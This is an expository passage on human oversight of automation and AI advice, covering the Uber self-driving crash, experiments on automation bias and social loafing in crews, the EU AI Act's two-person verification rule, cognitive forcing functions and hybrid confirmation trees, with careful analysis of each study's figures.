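Earlier, the second person sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted unusual events. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB found that this change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of safety. It did not find that a second operator would have prevented the crash, and nobody can know whether one would have.

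The board's two to four seconds apply to someone who can reach the brake. A passenger might have seen the pedestrian first, but would have had to recognize the danger and call out before the driver could look up, understand and react, all within the same few seconds.

Relieving the operator of note-taking would probably have made no difference on this trip, because the operator had not needed to use the tablet for the last 19 minutes.

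The most likely benefit of a colleague in the next seat is that the operator would not have watched a show. The NTSB suggests that a second operator can serve as a reminder of the first one's duties, and Uber encouraged operators to report each other's violations. But a colleague might also have tolerated the phone or used one too. The 18 violations that Uber recorded don't show which would have happened, because they span both one-operator and two-operator testing and the published figure doesn't separate them.

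Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the passenger seat, now explicitly responsible for watching the road as well as taking notes. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the delay before its own software braked. When Uber simulated the crash with updated software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

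According to the board, the second operator and real-time monitoring together begin to address the failures of oversight. Because Uber changed so much at once, even a perfect safety record afterwards could not have shown how much the second person contributed. The board also recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. Another developer has since acquired the unit, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the recommendation was closed in April 2024.

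### Crews compared with individuals

To measure the effect of a second person, researchers need to give the same task to pairs and to people working alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published such a comparison in 2000. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In a simulated flight, they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters told everyone that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

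In each pair, the pilot operated the joystick and all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid had missed and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either figure. Pairs missed many more events than they would have if partners missed them independently. With each person missing about 31% of the events, both would then miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six.

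There are several possible reasons. The co-pilot had to do arithmetic while monitoring, which by itself could reduce attention to the gauges. A co-pilot who did notice a wrong instruction had no button to press and had to persuade the pilot, and the instructions, as Skitka describes them, contain no rule for settling disagreements. Each partner may also have left the checking to the other. The experimenters did not record which displays each person checked, so they could not tell these explanations apart. A parallel simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in crews, but it included no pilots working alone for comparison.

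The student experiment also tested some simpler remedies. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Participants who were taught about omission and commission errors missed as many events as everyone else, but they followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six (43%) compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Skitka does not report how many correct instructions each group rejected, so some of the improvement may have come from a general suspicion of the aid.

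### Why two people may each do less

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. One possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, which means feeling less responsible for a duty because others share it. Another is that effort seems pointless. If one careful person can check the machine completely, a second check adds little, and neither partner may see much reason to be the careful one.

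People can also shift responsibility to the machine. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who agreed that the aid let them shift responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations do not show which came first, since students may have described the aid this way after noticing how much they relied on it.

Redundancy works well in engineering when parts fail independently. If two such parts each fail one time in ten, both fail together only one time in a hundred. But people who know that someone else is checking are not independent. To measure the effect, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people three simultaneous tasks in a simulated chemical plant. One task was to supervise an automated system, which they could check by clicking to open two readings. Some participants worked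 alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same system and that only the pair's joint performance would count. Partitions separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk.

The system presented 144 cases over about 48 minutes and never made a mistake, so the experimenters counted checks rather than missed failures.

| | Cases fully checked, out of 144 |
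|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One member of a pair | 85 |
| The two members of a pair combined | 125 |
| Two people each as careful as the person working alone (calculated) | 137 |

Members of pairs checked significantly less than people working alone, and the gap widened over time. Together, a pair checked more than one person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The last row assumes that two people skip cases independently. Compared with that row, loafing removed about half of what the second person could have added.

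The single person left 32 cases unchecked and the pair left 19, a reduction of about 40% if the difference is real. That would not justify a second salary in an office, but it might at a nuclear reactor, where the stakes are higher. The experiment had only 36 participants, too few to show whether the reduction is real, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a benefit.

How much loafing a pair can afford is easy to work out. If a person working alone checks a share p of the cases, and each member of a pair checks a share q independently, the pair covers more cases when

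q > 1 − √(1 − p).

People working alone in this experiment checked 78%, which puts the threshold at 53%. Members of pairs checked 59%, slightly above it. Larger groups may do worse. Cymek and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote in 2004 about security forces at nuclear sites. He argued that if each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

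Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured how many failures people found as well as how many checks they made. In two experiments, people who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and the two partners combined did no better than one person.

This is worse than we would expect from the loss of effort alone. If two people each find 25% fewer failures than a person working alone, and their misses are independent, together they still find more than that person would, unless that person finds more than about 89%. So either the people working alone were already very good, or partners tended to overlook the same failures, or the pairs' advantage was too small for the experiments to detect.

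### Checking after someone else, or after a robot

In many workplaces the second person checks the first person's finished work instead of watching alongside. The second person then has more information about the first, which can make their checking worse. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people inspected chemical products one after the other. Second inspectors who saw that the first made almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

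In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first inspector with a robot arm. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for 96 defects. Half worked more or less alone, while the others received boards with defects already marked, apparently by the robot. The robot only appeared to inspect the boards, and the experimenters had prepared the marks in advance. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, then omitted five defects.

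People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups searched about the same area of each board for about as long, and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. The Berlin experiments with a diagnostic aid had produced the same "looking-but-not-seeing".

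The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Each person had only five chances to show it, and the reported test statistic would not be significant on a stricter two-sided test. Social loafing also may not be the right name for it. People have a reason to relax after a robot has marked 72 defects without a mistake, whether or not they think of it as a teammate, and relaxing for that reason is ordinary automation complacency.

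Inspectors working after the robot were less alert to the defects it missed, but the combined result was still much better than human inspection alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the inspector added about three, for a total of roughly 94, assuming that inspectors left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 77, or 80%. The robot's errors were all misses, so the experiment could not show whether inspectors would have accepted a false mark or deleted a correct one.

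### Making each person answerable

Social loafing depends partly on anonymity. If only the joint result counts, nobody can tell which partner did the checking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, a third set of participants also shared the task with a partner but expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They each monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs outperformed single monitors. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a second person can help, and it came from changing how people were assessed, without changing the staffing or equipment.

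Other experiments on accountability had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in a separate experiment, also published in 2000, that students using an automated aid made fewer errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots in a similar simulator experiment in 1998. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

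These findings may differ because professional pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's extra demand changes little, whereas students who share an unfamiliar task with a stranger feel no such obligation until someone creates it. If so, individual feedback should help most where a job is routine and nobody normally sees who did the checking. To give that feedback, the organisation would first have to know which errors there were to find, as it would with the rule that returned the gauges to people who missed too many failures.

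Many industries rely on double-checking, but few researchers have tested it. For *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) searched six databases for quantitative studies outside healthcare and found only nine.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law nevertheless requires a second person in one use of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, contains a general duty concerning automation bias and this two-person rule. The "high-risk" legal category includes many uses of AI in employment, credit, policing and other sensitive areas.

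The general duty requires companies to supply high-risk systems that human overseers can understand, interpret and override. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. According to a European Commission summary, oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Critics call this a vague acknowledgement of human fallibility. Awareness is a modest goal that a company could try to meet with an on-screen warning, much like the "Verify" prompt that made no difference in Skitka's experiment. Explaining the two kinds of error in that experiment made people less likely to follow wrong advice, which gives some experimental support for training overseers, but it did not help them notice what the system had missed. Critics also object that the article does not seriously address how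 complacency grows as systems improve.

The two-person rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a camera feed with a database. The organisation using the system, called the deployer, may not act on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone.

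The requirement has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, and they probably include most of the organisations that want such systems. The rule also covers only matches that someone intends to act on. Nobody has to check anything when the software fails to recognise a person, so the rule addresses commission errors but not omissions.

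When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so deployers should check the amended text before relying on either date.

### Independent judgements or two signatures

The value of the rule depends on whether the two people check each match "separately". Suppose face-matching software reports 100 matches, of which 80 are correct. Each checker confirms 95% of the correct matches and 30% of the wrong ones. The organisation acts only on matches that both people confirm.

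| Who checks | Correct matches confirmed (of 80) | Wrong matches confirmed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 76 | 6 |
| Two people, the second repeating the first one's verdict | 76 | 6 |
| Two people whose errors are independent | 72 | 2 |
| Two people working separately, where four wrong matches are lookalikes who fool everyone | 72 | 4 |

If the second person just agrees with the first, the organisation pays for a second person who adds no judgement. If the two people check independently, they remove two-thirds of the wrong confirmations but also lose about four correct matches because one of them rejects the match. Over-reliance falls and under-reliance rises. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a decision to detain someone, but it may not be for a search for a missing child.

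The last row shows that separate rooms are not enough, because both people look at a candidate that the same software selected for its similar face, and the hardest cases are hard for both of them. Here each person still confirms six wrong matches, but four of them are the same for both people. The second check now removes fewer than two wrong matches, and it still removes about four correct ones.

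The Act requires little that would prevent the second person from copying the first. Its Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to belong to the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Under the recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. The rule does not forbid showing the second person the first one's answer. If the two disagree, the organisation may not act, but the rule does not specify what happens next. An organisation could appoint a third person as a tiebreaker.

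Authority also matters. A junior employee who has to confirm a match that a supervisor has already approved, or justify every refusal to a manager, may formally have the "authority" the law requires but still find it much easier to agree. The co-pilots in Skitka's experiment, who could object but could not press a button, were in a similar position.

A deployer could go beyond the rule by hiding the first person's verdict until the second has answered, and by not assigning either of them the job while they have other urgent work. It could also add known false matches to the queue and tell each person how many they let through, since expecting individual feedback restored the benefit of a second monitor in Cymek's experiments. Finally, it could check the logs for second confirmations that regularly follow the first within a second or two, which are unlikely to involve much checking.

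## Making people think before they take AI advice

When a person works alone with an AI, the software can hold back its recommendation until the person has thought about the case, much as a team can hide one checker's verdict from another. Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through checklists, pause for a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. Holding back the recommendation needs no second person, so it is one of the easiest forms of orchestration to try.

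### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps on a meal-editing task. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so random guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about one time in ten.

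A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the questions. In the others, it missed the main source of carbohydrate on the plate and suggested replacing a food already low in carbohydrate.

Some participants worked without the AI. Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four possible replacements. One of these designs also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same suggestion and explanation but delayed them:

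- Answering first: participants chose without help, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Waiting: participants looked at the meal for 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- Asking: the advice appeared only if participants clicked a button.

The researchers recruited 260 online workers and analysed data from 199 of them. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly removed ingredients that were not on the plate. Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two designs.

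| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing steps cut over-reliance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. They recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice, which left people still well below the 49% of the same questions that people without the AI answered correctly. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting.

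Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because the forcing steps made people somewhat more doubtful of good advice as well as bad. People with ordinary explanations removed the right ingredient in about 54 of every 75 questions where the AI was right and two of every 25 where it was wrong, or 56 out of 100 overall. People with forcing steps did so in about 50 of the 75 and seven of the 25. Their accuracy when the AI was right therefore seems to have been lower, at about 67% compared with 72%. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the five-point gap could be chance. Both groups would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time.

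Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but neither difference was significant. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly that the less people trusted and liked a design, the better they did when the AI was wrong. These correlations could also arise because people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

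The researchers then split the participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. High scorers followed wrong suggestions 77% of the time without the steps and 57% with them. Low scorers' rate fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the steps mostly help people who already like to think, and worry that using them could widen the gap between the two groups.

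The evidence that high scorers benefited more from the forcing designs is weaker than it looks. When the AI was wrong, the share of high scorers' answers with the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29%, and the share for low scorers rose from 9% to 26%, both significant increases. The gap is clearer only for the whole answer, where high scorers rose from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to 6%. But a significant change in one half of a sample and a non-significant change in the other does not show that the two changes differ. The high scorers were also the group that liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

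### Why explanations often fail

Many designers hoped that explanations would make forcing steps unnecessary, because a person who can see the AI's reasons should be able to spot the bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this more fairly than most earlier studies by using questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In most earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

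The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two of them, workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, which clearly shows complementarity. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. On the other two tasks, the AI's advice also improved scores, and explaining it did not significantly improve them further. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly help either.

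On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The averages hid these opposite effects. The explanations persuaded people to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. For example, someone who sees a positive opening sentence highlighted may stop there and miss the complaint at the end of the review.

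How much harm this persuasion does depends on how accurate the AI is. When an AI is right 84% of the time, correct advice is just over five times as common as wrong advice, so following correct advice one percentage point more often makes up for following wrong advice just over five points more often. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI can therefore look useful in any study with a strong AI.

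The book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved participants' accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught participants to rely on the AI less. In all three tasks, participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so a lack of feedback, which Berger and colleagues identified as a weakness of most such experiments, cannot explain why the explanations failed here.

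*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) explains over-reliance on AI advice by how people weigh the effort of checking it against the benefits, much as Moray and Inagaki did for monitoring. Its five experiments involved 731 participants. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, explanations in these experiments reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku much faster than they could solve it, but a reader shown a highlighted phrase in a review still has to read the rest to check the AI's answer.

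After a forcing step, such as spending 30 seconds on a question or having to answer it first, people save little effort by accepting the AI's advice unread. Another remedy is to make checking easier. For instance, *Human-AI Complementarity* tested showing fact-checkers the evidence an AI had found without its verdict.

### Experiments that count both errors

The more useful successors to the meal experiment measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

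In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 participants answer before seeing any advice. Participants answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers gave correct and incorrect advice equally often. Because they had each person's first answer, they could limit their count of reliance to cases where the advice contradicted that answer.

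Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice still often trusted it too much or too little. They got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% after the advice, but would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. In the jar estimation task, their average error was about 46% before the advice and 47% after it. Always choosing the better of the two estimates would have reduced it to 29%.

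The experiment also compared plain advice with three additions:

- A reminder under every answer to verify the information.
- Red highlighting on words about which the model was uncertain.
- An "implicit answer", meaning an argument or calculation that stopped short of stating the conclusion, so that participants had to work it out.

On the logic questions, the highlighting and the implicit answer made people significantly better at keeping their own answer when the advice was wrong. People also followed correct advice less often, but not significantly so. On the jars, the implicit answer again helped people resist bad advice, but it also significantly increased under-reliance by the most sensitive measure. People took considerably longer with the implicit answer, too.

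The plain reminder did best on the logic questions, where it lowered both over-reliance and under-reliance, but it brought no such improvement on the jar task. One good result out of two tasks is weak evidence, especially since a very similar prompt made no significant difference in Skitka's student experiment. Bo and colleagues also expect users to stop noticing a fixed warning. None of the additions significantly changed how many final answers were correct. This is partly because the study counted a switch from one wrong logic answer to another as over-reliance, even though such a switch doesn't affect accuracy.

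Longer AI output is harder to check than a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review five pieces of AI writing, each with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the writing. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

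People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts and rejected the fewest sound ones, and the paper's summary presents the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing over-reliance. But after correction for multiple comparisons, it was significantly better only than the what-if question, not than clicking "Proceed". The what-if group accepted flawed drafts more often than any other group, including the control group. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's advantage reversed, and its odds of an accurate judgement were less than half those of the control group. Because the raw and adjusted results conflict, the experiment gives little reason to add either question.

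Results from professional subjects are no more encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed most clearly among people with a low need for cognition, which gives some support to the concern Buçinca and colleagues raised. *AI Watchdog* also cites work in which people who saw only part of an AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who got no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution did better still.

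### The experiments in which people stopped saying "I don't know"

Access to AI advice cut people's willingness to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3% and their accuracy from 27% to 9%, according to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026). Several news outlets reported the result in July 2026.

The figures come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The drop from 44% to 3% was the largest of the five and came from an experiment with 310 people. In another experiment, where participants also had to rate their confidence, the drop was from 17% to 1%. The accuracy figures combine three later experiments and cover only participants who had no money at stake.

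The choice of questions matters more. All participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film or the vehicle a character drives. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment participants queried it live, and in the other four they saw wrong answers it had produced earlier. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the vehicle question wrong but often got the others right.

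The 9% accuracy doesn't measure how well people do with AI in general, because the advice here was nearly always wrong and anyone who followed it would be too. The scoring may also have widened the gap a little. The researchers accepted "a car" as a correct answer to the vehicle question, but not a specific, wrong car model suggested by the AI.

How people used the option to decline is more informative. Two of the experiments differed only in whether participants had to ask for the advice, as in the third forcing step of the meal experiment, or saw it automatically. Half of the participants in each earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

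| | "I don't know", no money at stake | Correct, no money at stake | "I don't know", money at stake | Correct, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 28% | 41% | 27% |
| AI on request | 2% | 11% | 8% | 16% |
| No AI (second experiment) | 35% | 27% | 39% | 27% |
| AI shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Hiding the advice behind a button made little difference. Participants with no money at stake pressed it for an average of 5.3 of the six questions and almost never declined to answer. Putting money at stake had a clearer effect, reducing the average to 4.5 requests and making people more accurate when they had the AI, but most of the drop in "I don't know" answers remained.

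Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that, and most people would expect an AI to know film trivia. Under the payment rule, anyone who thought an answer was more likely right than wrong would expect to gain money by giving it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI and money at stake rated theirs at 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for people without the AI. Given that confidence, answering was the logical choice. Their mistake was being too confident, and it cost them money. By the published averages, a person with the AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about eight cents for a person without it.

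In the experiments, people gained confidence from fluent answers without allowing for the chance that the AI was guessing, and some would have done better to ignore the AI. Because the AI was almost never right, the experiments could not measure under-reliance. The payments helped by making people consult the AI less and override it more, but with a reliable AI the same caution would have made them miss correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually good.

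### When the step is worth imposing

A forcing step raises overall accuracy only if

(1 − p) × g > p × l,

where p is the AI's accuracy, g is the improvement in people's accuracy when the AI is wrong, and l is the loss when it is right. In the meal experiment g was 19 percentage points and l, by the rough calculation above, about five. With those values the step pays only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right in 95 cases out of 100, it would gain about one correct answer and lose nearly five. It would still be worth imposing if following wrong advice did more than five times as much harm as rejecting good advice, as it might when the advice is to operate on someone. The two values will differ from one job to another, so an organisation would have to measure them on its own cases.

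Forcing steps also take time. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to every 100 cases. In the meal experiment, forcing steps yielded about one more correct ingredient per 100 questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Irritation is harder to measure. In interviews that Ghosh and colleagues held with 12 people, one called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful" and another complained that the what-if question interrupted their thinking, but only one preferred having no question. Dropout figures from the main experiment are ambiguous. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, yet 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. The assumptions question may have driven away a quarter of its users, but 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both questions, so the burden of answering cannot be the whole explanation.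 Uneven dropout also weakens the comparison between groups, because the people who stayed may have been more patient.

The benefit could easily disappear if forcing steps lead some people to stop using the AI. In the meal experiment, people removed the right ingredient 42% of the time without the AI, 56% with ordinary explanations and 57% with forcing steps. If the steps made more than about one user in 15 give up on the AI, average accuracy would fall below 56%. Nobody in these experiments could switch to a simpler tool, as employees often can, and the longest sessions lasted about an hour. Over months, people might also learn to type any answer that gets them to the advice.

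For these reasons, Buçinca and colleagues recommend using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to change the outcome. By the same arithmetic, the step improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one in five of the selected cases. Suppose an AI makes five errors in 100 cases, and its ten least confident cases include four of them. Imposing the step on those ten would gain about half a correct answer on average and add five minutes of waiting. Imposing it on all 100 would lose almost four correct answers and add 50 minutes. Selecting cases by confidence fails if the AI is confident when it is wrong.

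The person's ability also matters, because thinking first helps only someone who has a reasonable chance of reaching the answer. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proposes that a chatbot should interrupt users more in fields they know less well. In the pilot, models given a language-technology expert's profile intervened in 3% of computing questions and in all of the medical and legal ones. Models given a literature professor's profile intervened in every computing question and in none of the humanities ones. The pilot tested only how the models behaved, and no person made a decision in it. It also leaves open whether an interruption helps a lawyer who knows no medicine and who may need a doctor's help instead.

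If an organisation does require a step before people take AI advice, having them answer first is better than making them wait or click a button in one respect, because it records what each person thought before seeing the advice. Once the outcomes are known, the organisation can use that record to calculate how often each person follows good advice and how often they follow bad advice. It can also combine the person's answer with the AI's by a fixed rule, without asking the person to reconsider.

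## Separate judgments with a tiebreaker: the hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree is a fixed rule for combining a person's answer with an AI's. The two judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final. Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023) proposed the procedure in *Confirmation trees* for decisions that people are reluctant, or may not be legally allowed, to leave to a machine. On a yes-or-no question, the final answer is always one that at least one person gave.

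The tree is a small but complete example of orchestration. It sets who judges what and who decides, and it calls in a second person when the first person and the AI disagree. Unlike a confidence threshold, this rule can catch high-confidence AI errors, if the first person gives a different answer.

### Comparison with ordinary advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the AI-as-advisor arrangement, where the AI makes a recommendation and one person accepts or rejects it. The study used ten existing datasets in which 1,229 people made more than 41,000 judgements on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

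The researchers simulated the tree rather than having teams use it. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided, added the AI's answer, and calculated how often the tree would have been right. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. In four datasets the interval for the gain included zero, so the evidence comes mainly from the pooled result and the consistent direction of the differences.

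Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with advice that came with an explanation, using 16 experimental conditions from four of the datasets and another 50,390 decisions. They counted the tree as better in 11 conditions, about equal in two and worse in three. The 11 wins are weaker support than that count implies. In three of them, people saw an explanation, such as highlighted words, but not the AI's answer, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject. In seven of the other eight, the interval for the gain included zero. The remaining win was in a study of dermatologists, where the tree gained about three points.

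### Where the extra correct answers come from

Across the ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time and disagreed with an unaided person in about a third of cases. The two procedures differ only in how they settle those disagreements.

| When the AI and the first person disagree | Cases per 100 | Advised person ends up right | Tiebreaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
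| AI wrong, person right | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who received AI advice mostly kept their first answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. Tiebreakers had no first answer to defend, and when the AI was right, they sided with it about twice as often as people who received advice.

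The 34% may be a little low. In four datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to estimate how often people changed their minds. Where no unaided person disagreed with the AI, the researchers set the acceptance rate to zero. The pooled gain of 4.45 points does not depend on these estimates.

When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than people advised by the AI and 17 points worse than people with no AI. When the AI was right, the tree did about ten points better than advised people. It did better than them overall because the AI was right more than three times as often as it was wrong. The figures agree only roughly, since the averages in the table imply a larger gap with advised people when the AI was wrong, and a total gain of 3.5 points rather than the 4.45 found in the direct comparison.

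The tree therefore mainly reduces under-reliance, but it increases over-reliance. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the final answer matched the AI's 53% of the time under the tree and 20% of the time under ordinary advice. Excessive trust cannot be the cause, because the tiebreaker never saw the AI's answer. Cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The tiebreaker made the same mistake independently, so warnings about automation bias would not help.

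Whether the tree is better than ordinary advice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Per 100 cases, the tree gains about eight correct answers where the AI is right and loses about 2.7 where the AI is wrong. Ordinary advice is therefore better if going along with a wrong AI does more than about three times as much harm as overruling a right one.

On average, the tree does no better than the AI alone. Each is right in 21 of the 34 disagreements. On a yes-or-no question, the tree departs from the AI only when two people have separately given the opposite answer. This happens on average in about 12 cases in 100, and the two people are right in half of them. The first person alone would score about 69%, an advised person between 73% and 74%, and both the tree and the AI 77%. Ordinary advice thus keeps a little over half of the AI's advantage over the person, while the tree keeps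 all of it but adds nothing. In individual datasets where advised people outperformed the AI, the tree did so by a wider margin, and where they did worse than the AI, the tree came closer to matching it.

### The two accuracy formulas

Berger and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. Let p be the AI's accuracy and h the accuracy of an unaided person. Let r be how often an advised person adopts right advice that contradicts their own answer, and w how often they adopt wrong advice that does so. Then

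accuracy of the tree = hp + h(1 − p)h + (1 − h)ph

accuracy with advice = hp + h(1 − p)(1 − w) + (1 − h)pr

In both lines, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. The formulas differ only in that the tree has h where the advice formula has r and 1 − w. To match the tree, an advised person has to judge contradictory advice as accurately as a colleague would judge the case from scratch. If people are right 80% of the time alone, that could mean adopting 80% of the right advice and rejecting 80% of the wrong advice.

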